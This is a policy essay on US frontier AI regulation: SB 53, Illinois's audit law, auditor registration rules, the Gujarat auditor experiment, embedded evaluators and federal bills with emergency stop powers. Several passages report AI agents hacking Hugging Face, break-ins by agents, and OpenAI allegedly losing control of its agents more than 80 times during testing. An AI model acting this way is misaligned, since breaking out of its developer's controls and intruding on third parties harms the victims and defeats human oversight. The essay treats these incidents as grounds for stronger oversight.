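They do not consider SB 53 sufficient and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor who also helped lead the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the state office that receives developers' reports. Some supporters of the argument therefore helped design the approach or now work for companies that benefit from it,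 though this does not discredit the argument.

### The case against

ARI made the opposing case a year earlier. It called SB 53 a good first step but said the law lacks a way to verify compliance, minimum standards, a way to update the rules quickly, and emergency powers. ARI was arguing against using SB 53 as a national law, so some of its points apply less strongly to California.

The objection about slow updates applies more to Congress, which can take years to amend a law, than to California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. In 2026 the legislature passed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which provide for independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

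The lack of minimum standards is more serious. ARI argues that a company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not consider them important. It also points out that if a developer finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 requires it to reduce that risk only if its own framework does. A defender of SB 53 could reply that no leading company has written such an empty framework and that one would attract a lot of criticism, but a law is needed most for companies that do not mind criticism.

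The 2025 California report supports ARI's position on verification. It states that "transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent verification. SB 53 adopted most of what the report recommended on transparency but little of what it recommended on verification. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but the statute mostly gives those bodies summaries written by the companies. The state can investigate a breach only if it has a reason to suspect one.

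The case for flexible rules does not justify this gap. Uncertainty about AI is a good reason not to set a virology score in law, but it makes access to developers' records more valuable. A legislature could let each company choose its own thresholds and still let inspectors read the test results, much as bank supervisors examine models they did not build. Evidence-first lawmaking seems to need this access, because legislators who rely on the companies' own summaries may learn little about what goes wrong.

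SB 53 is meant to gather evidence about emerging risks, but its incident rules did not require a report on one of the most informative events of 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

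OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define such an incident as conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would improve the law, but it would not cover a model that broke through only its own developer's controls. OpenAI asked for stronger internal cybersecurity rules to address those cases.

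### Enforcement so far

California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. In the state's first major case against a frontier developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites much older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers business practices that other laws forbid.

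The older laws give the state clear advantages. A public nuisance claim does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A court can also order a company to stop dangerous conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its framework. The complaint still uses the idea behind SB 53, since it alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

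OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The investigation before the lawsuit tested how well the state can verify a developer's claims. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.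 If both statements are accurate, the state learned how often OpenAI had lost control but little about why. An inspector with regular access to OpenAI's records might have learned both before the attack on Hugging Face.

Newsom also moved towards firmer rules on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, four months after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins.

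## Legal audit rights and rules for auditors

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of the law copies California's SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have made large developers hire an auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the final law left this out. METR could read Anthropic's unredacted reports only because the company agreed, whereas auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to such documents.

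### What SB 315 requires

From 1 January 2028, Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. Like SB 53, Section 10 covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

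The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor must show that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

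The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. The report lists the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

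The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A bad result carries no separate penalty, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same fines, and the report could help the Attorney General find such violations.

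The public may wait a while for the first audit report. Illinois will not require developers to follow a framework until the day the audit duty begins, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. An audit covering all of 2028 could not appear before 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

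### An example audit

Suppose a developer's framework contains 60 commitments that an auditor can check. The auditor lists them, asks for evidence of each, and tests a sample of the records. Staff kept 57. They broke the other three by filing the minutes of one safety meeting late, testing a slightly older version of a model than the one they released, and leaving a biological weapons filter off on one platform for a month.

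If every commitment counts equally, the developer complied with 95% of its framework. But the missing filter could matter more than the other 59 commitments together, and the Act does not define "substantially" or "material". One careful auditor might write that the developer substantially complied except for the filter, and another that it did not substantially comply. Both reports would give the Attorney General the same facts, but newspapers would probably print very different headlines about them.

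To find the missing filter, the auditor would need the settings for every route to the model. The developer might argue that some of these are not "reasonably necessary", and the Act does not specify who settles such a dispute. The auditor could refuse to sign. The state could also argue that a developer that withholds necessary files has not had the required audit, which would expose it to the fine.

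The auditor might also want to ask the engineers why nobody noticed. The Act guarantees access to materials but does not mention staff interviews or use of the models. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have guaranteed access to personnel too.

### What auditing standards supply

The Illinois Act requires the auditor to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It is a dedicated AI law but takes its audit method from existing practice, which puts it between those who favor existing assurance regimes and those who favor dedicated AI laws.

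The wording is loose, though, because to American accountants "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial statements. The AICPA's attestation standards, the American counterpart of ISAE 3000, fit better, and one of them covers compliance with laws and contracts. Legislators probably had something like these standards in mind but did not name them. They also did not specify reasonable or limited assurance, so two developers could buy audits of very different depth and both satisfy the law. The EU avoided this problem by requiring reasonable assurance in its audits of online platforms.

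Existing standards add much to the Act's rules on auditor independence. The Act bans auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but it is unclear whether this covers a firm that earns large consulting fees from the developer, as Arthur Andersen did from Enron. Professional rules limit when auditors can check their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's controls would have trouble auditing them a year later.

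The standards also set out how auditors should gather evidence. For example, an auditor who can check the logs should not rely on a manager's word that a filter was on. This gives auditors a professional reason to ask for more than organisation charts.

Auditors may have trouble documenting their work. They have to keep enough records for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and why they reached their conclusion, but the Act lets a developer limit notes and forbid copies. Auditors could perhaps solve this by keeping the working papers in a locked room at the developer's office, though someone would then have to make sure that the developer preserved the papers and gave later reviewers access. The Act makes the developer keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but it has no such rule for working papers.

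Auditing standards do not contain criteria for catastrophic risk, so for most of Section 10 the auditor must audit against the developer's own framework. If a promise in the framework is too vague to audit, the auditor may have to say so in the report. This public statement would be useful and might push developers to write more clearly. They could also respond by promising only what is easy to document, such as holding a meeting before each release.

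### Compliance or adequacy

SB 315 mostly requires a compliance review. For example, a framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model. The auditor can confirm that the right people held this review and looked at the test results, but does not have to decide whether their conclusion was correct. Even the auditor's recommendations concern only how to ensure compliance.

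But the audit could come closer to assessing adequacy in two ways. The first is through the assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law does not define the term. If auditors use the usual meaning, they will also judge how well the controls are designed, as in a SOC 2 examination. A control that depends on one engineer remembering to switch on a filter would then be rated poorly, even if the engineer had remembered all year.

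The second is the ban on misleading statements, which the audit covers because it is also in Section 10. An Illinois auditor would have a right to both versions of a document like Anthropic's August report, and would have to consider whether the public version was misleading about how much AI had sped up research. The same applies if a developer calls its risk "low" when its internal analysis suggests otherwise.

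This could make the Illinois audit considerably more useful than a checklist. However, the Act has the same good-faith exemption as SB 53, and a developer could still pass the audit with a threshold that it set too high but described honestly.

The Illinois audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in Section 15. An auditor would check incident handling only as far as the developer made promises about it in its framework. This gap seems accidental, because Illinois will accept a future federal law as a substitute for its own only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

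### What the state gets to see

The Illinois auditor may know much more than the state does, because a developer can redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The Attorney General and the emergency agency also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the redactions. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain unredacted reports sometimes, because they exempted any in its possession from freedom of information requests. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in an investigation, but in California, OpenAI allegedly answered the state's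 subpoenas with public material and redacted messages.

Companies have good reasons to hide some details from the public, such as how to get around a filter. Those reasons apply much less to a few state officials reading in a secure room. Illinois could let the Attorney General read the full report, much as PCAOB inspectors can read financial auditors' files.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

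Illinois made audits mandatory but left most of the rules for auditors to the profession. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 on who may audit AI, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A voluntary review of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it.

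Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though they may accept a reasonable fee.
- They may not audit a system or control that they materially designed, built or ran.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the developer while working on its audit.
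- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility at the developer in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the employment rule barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can now start job talks with the developer within days of finishing the audit and join it soon afterwards. This is a weakness in a field where developers recruit from the same small group of experts.

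The auditor must also disclose in the report what the audit did not cover and any material gaps in access or evidence. METR voluntarily disclosed Anthropic's decision to drop METR's check on computing power, and a rule like this would have made that disclosure mandatory.

The law treats accountants as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they hold a California licence and follow the AICPA's rules, including its attestation standards. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the Board of Accountancy. Auditors without such a licence have to follow the new rules directly and can lose their registration. But California does not test them before registering them, and the register must include a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

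The second law, SB 813, does more to ensure that auditors are competent. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must explain their tests and methods. They may charge market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and it can suspend an organisation for conflicts of interest, poor records or security lapses.

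Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary. It gives the developer some legal benefit, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the model, although the audit does not settle the case.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have done much more to set standards for adequacy. The committee's analysis from July describes a seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and another that included criteria for judging whether measures against foreseeable risks were adequate and whether a system had reached an appropriate level of risk. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. That was a fair criticism of the commission, but the final law drops both the commission and the duty to write those standards. Its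 only test is whether an organisation can assess risks and identify suitable ways of measuring them. Auditors will probably have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Virginia has done the least so far. Its HB 797 would originally have created a state licence for verification organisations, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but the version that became law in April only orders a study. Under the text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission is to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist, and to report by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

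A state could write rules for auditors before it requires audits, or require audits first. California's committee concluded that the main obstacle to past audit bills was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. It cited a letter from business groups that called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". That description had some merit, but the groups were opposing AB 1405, a bill that would help create such a framework. Legislators who waited for a mature profession might wait a long time, because few firms will train auditors if nobody is required to buy audits.

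Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, a year before California must open its register. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Federal legislators have taken up the idea of audits too, and the FRONTIER Act provides for verification organisations.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

None of these laws changes who picks the auditor, and there is good evidence from another industry that the choice matters. Since 1996, many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire outside environmental auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, as developers will in Illinois.

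Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. They took 473 factories, mostly around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them into a new system at random for two years. The others kept the old one. The new system had four features:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
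2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and took the same readings again. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system, so they could check both groups of auditors' reports against independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

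Emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

Because the researchers assigned factories to groups at random, the difference is unlikely to come from cleaner factories choosing more honest auditors. However, they changed several things at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of assigning auditors at random from the effects of better pay and back-checks. A legislature that copied only one of these changes might not get the full effect.

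### Which features the new laws adopt

| Feature in Gujarat | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client picks the auditor | No | No |
| A central fund pays | No | No |
| The fee does not depend on a favourable result | Yes | Yes, for verification organisations |
| Independent engineers back-check a random sample | No | No, but the state can investigate complaints |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | No | No |

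Illinois and California have adopted the easiest feature, a ban on results-based fees. The ban stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. That temptation may be stronger in AI than in Gujarat, because there are so few large developers that an auditor who loses one could lose much of its business.

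Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas only a handful of organisations can now assess a frontier model. An auditor that moved between rivals would also learn secrets from several of them. METR's pilot with four competing developers suggests that developers can accept this, at least if they trust the assessor. The state could pick an auditor at random from a short list of qualified firms and let the developer object if that firm has a serious conflict of interest.

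A central fund looks easier. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic itself suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators in a June 2026 policy proposal. The state would still have to pay enough to attract people whom developers also want to hire.

Back-checks would suit the parts of an audit that produce definite answers. A second team could recheck whether the right manager approved access to the model weights, whether a filter was on, and whether a test gave the score in the report. If the team rechecked one item in five at random, an auditor who had invented five results would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being caught at least once, and one who had invented ten would have about an 89% chance. The second team would also need access, which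 no law currently gives it.

The method works less well for judgments about catastrophic risk. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but two teams that disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon have no comparable measurement to settle the question.

The factories probably cut their emissions because they feared the regulator, which could punish serious violations and order plants to close. Honest reports helped the regulator choose which plants to act against. If the Illinois auditor reports that a developer's safeguards are failing, the Attorney General can seek a fine, but the Act gives no one the power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

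### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has proposed another way to solve the access problem. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities and let outsiders confirm the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would permanently open its safety practices to outside evaluators. According to Krywko, they would work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings.

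Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It argues that outsiders should instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

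Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view was "extremely naive". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Documents alone are of little use, in his view, and giving an auditor a million of them has the same effect as giving none. But he fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will make friends there and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

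Chiodo's two concerns are in tension, because evaluators who talk to staff every day will learn more but probably also grow fonder of them. Bank supervisors have the same problem with examiners who work on site, and reduce it by moving senior examiners to another bank after some years. AI evaluators could rotate too, and a colleague who had never worked at the company could review their conclusions. METR did something similar when one of its staff had discussed a job with Anthropic.

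The early evidence is mildly encouraging. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published its finding that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls to slow down, publicity that a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. But METR had done most of the work before October, and three weeks is too short for friendships to form at the office.

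The other main objection concerns redaction. Anthropic keeps the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei promised that the company would not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

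Chiodo goes too far, since a report that explained how to bypass a biological weapons filter would be dangerous to publish in full. Edwards has the better point, because an unfavourable finding can easily also be proprietary, for instance if it shows how fast a company's secret training methods are improving. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative on that subject.

Anthropic's June proposal for legislation would partly address this problem. Evaluators would have to state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered, and they would generally be free to publish their concerns as long as they protected confidential information. Readers would learn when something important had been redacted, but not what it was, so a regulator who could read the full text would still be valuable.

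Anthropic can also withdraw its evaluators' permanent access whenever it wants, and other developers need not offer the same. In Illinois, a developer cannot cancel the audit, but the auditor has no explicit right to talk to staff or try the models. A law could give auditors the kind of access that Anthropic's evaluators have and let someone other than the developer decide when it ends.

### Who is qualified

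Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues that the assurance profession already knows how to make outside assessments credible. She warns that under the White House Accord, two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She would set minimum qualifications for assessors and require them to disclose commercial ties before they start. Assessors would also use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Their reports would state what they did not examine, so that customers do not mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement.

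The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if customers or governments demanded it. The argument is still sound on independence, and much of it matches California law. It is less convincing as a complete solution, because accreditation does not supply the missing criteria for catastrophic risk.

Desai wants technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, to work with assurance professionals such as accountants, who know how to test controls and evidence. She says that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Chiodo goes further and thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles.

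Few organisations could meet that standard today. An accounting firm would have trouble finding someone to judge how a developer trains its models, and METR has far less experience than a large audit firm in checking thousands of access records. Illinois lets an auditor form a joint team by contracting the experts it lacks. The lead auditor would still have to sign for the experts' conclusions, and should understand them well enough to notice a bad one.

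Anthropic's choice of METR and Accenture as evaluators shows how hard it will be to find evaluators who are both expert and independent. The company says evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets this standard, although it uses Anthropic's models for free. Accenture helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership the two companies expanded in December 2025. This work may be a small part of Accenture's revenue because the firm is so large, but California's rule on business relationships would at least require someone to ask whether the partnership could affect its judgment. The Illinois ban on financial interests might not cover the partnership.

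## Legal thresholds and powers to stop a model

An Illinois auditor who finds that a developer's safeguards are failing can report this, but the developer can still release its model. To prevent that, a legislature would have to give someone the power to stop a release, along with a test for when to use it.

A law on frontier AI can settle three matters. The first is coverage, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to develop a model or by the developer's revenue. The second is the capability threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. The third is what happens when a model reaches that threshold, which might be extra safeguards, a refusal to allow its release, or an order to suspend a model already in use.

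### What state laws leave to developers

California, New York and Illinois set legal thresholds only for which developers their laws cover. Developers still write their own capability thresholds and decide what to do when a model reaches one. These states can fine a developer for breaking the rules it wrote, but they cannot impose stricter rules or block the model's release. The European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

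California legislators tried to go further with SB 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

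A legal threshold for coverage is easy to enforce when it is set in computing operations or dollars, because anyone with the records can count them. But it is a weak measure of danger, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses.

The federal government has started work on its own capability threshold. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a 2026 executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The results determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the tests, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

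### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal attempt to go beyond coverage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

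| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
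| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test would cover some companies that SB 53 largely exempts. A start-up that spent $3 billion on AI over three years but earned only $100 million would fall below California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year and avoid most of SB 53's duties, but it would count as large under the federal bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argues that tying coverage to spending spares smaller companies unnecessary paperwork.

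A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the coverage lines every two years, but could only raise them. This restriction seems to be a mistake. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved every eight months, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take only an eighth of that after two years. It would fall outside the law although it was just as dangerous, and the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the line.

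The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, with some fixes. Auditors would have a right to interview staff and inspect systems as well as read documents. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. This avoids SB 53's uncertainty about how to count violations, but a developer that expected a new model to bring in an extra $9 million a day might still find it cheaper to pay the fines.

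### Verifiers who judge adequacy

The bill would go beyond compliance for the very large developers by requiring each to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No enacted US state law requires such a judgement.

An assessor applying for a licence would send the Under Secretary a plan with its proposed tests, measures and methods. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete. The assessor would therefore apply criteria that the developer had not written, though the developer would still choose among the licensed assessors and might prefer the one with the least demanding methods.

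The organisation would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the organisation would have another seven to give its opinion on the response. If the organisation concluded that a model's new ability invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read everything unredacted, which no official in Illinois has an explicit right to do.

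The bill would penalise a developer for failing to answer a report, but would not itself require the developer to make the corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On a plain reading, the developer meets this standard as long as the chance of the catastrophe is below 5%, though few people would accept a nuclear plant on those terms.

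The definition also does not require cheap improvements. If the chance of catastrophe were 2%, a $10 million filter that halved it would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, but the developer could leave it out because the model's benefits already outweighed the risk. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" would require the filter. The federal test also allows more risk for a more useful model, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones in danger. A verifier could apply a stricter standard if it assigned a much higher dollar value to lives, but the bill does not require this.

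Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organisations, welcomed the bill. According to Capitol Releases, he argued that freezing "the perfect rules" in place won't work and called for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private verifiers can update a test faster than Congress can amend a law. But the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so their accountability would rest almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke a licence.

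### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover training and internal use as well as release. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
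2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can issue a final order, with written findings, for 90 days. Renewals of up to 90 days each need fresh findings.

If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. The two orders together could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal, a little longer than the estimated 110 days between major releases. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and successors trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not use these to avoid it.

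Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum fine alone would exceed the extra $9 million a day in the earlier example, so this is probably the first American penalty in this field large enough to change a company's decision about whether to comply.

But a developer's safeguards can be inadequate even when its model is not about to cause a catastrophe. A verification organisation might conclude that a filter misses too many requests for help with pathogens, without being able to say that an attack is coming. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and does not specify a probability. A cautious Secretary, who bears the burden of proof, might wait for evidence that becomes available only when the attack happens.

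Political appointees would also hold the powers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that under the July text the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. A Secretary could be tempted to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The bill has some protection against this, since Congress would get a copy of each order within three days and a court could strike down an arbitrary final order.

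### Pre-emption and the November revision

In return for these duties, the July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies these laws as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still have enforced general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably have survived.

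Supporters wanted one set of rules instead of fifty. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues against the sweeping pre-emption in the bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considers it worse than nothing as written because of the pre-emption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft under negotiation in September proposed a similar exchange, combining a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

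Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the main change is that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Illinois would therefore be free to keep its audits. The revision keeps the verification organisations and the government's power to block dangerous models. But it has lost the bipartisan backing that made the July bill look passable, because Obernolte, who co-led that version, has not formally joined the new one. Trahan says they are still talking.

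### Approval before release, and government evaluators

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the Secretary intervenes, while Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

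The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
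| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | One Republican and two Democrats |

Testing before internal use matters because a developer waiting for a licence could otherwise use the model for its own research, or lose control of the model before any outsider had seen it.

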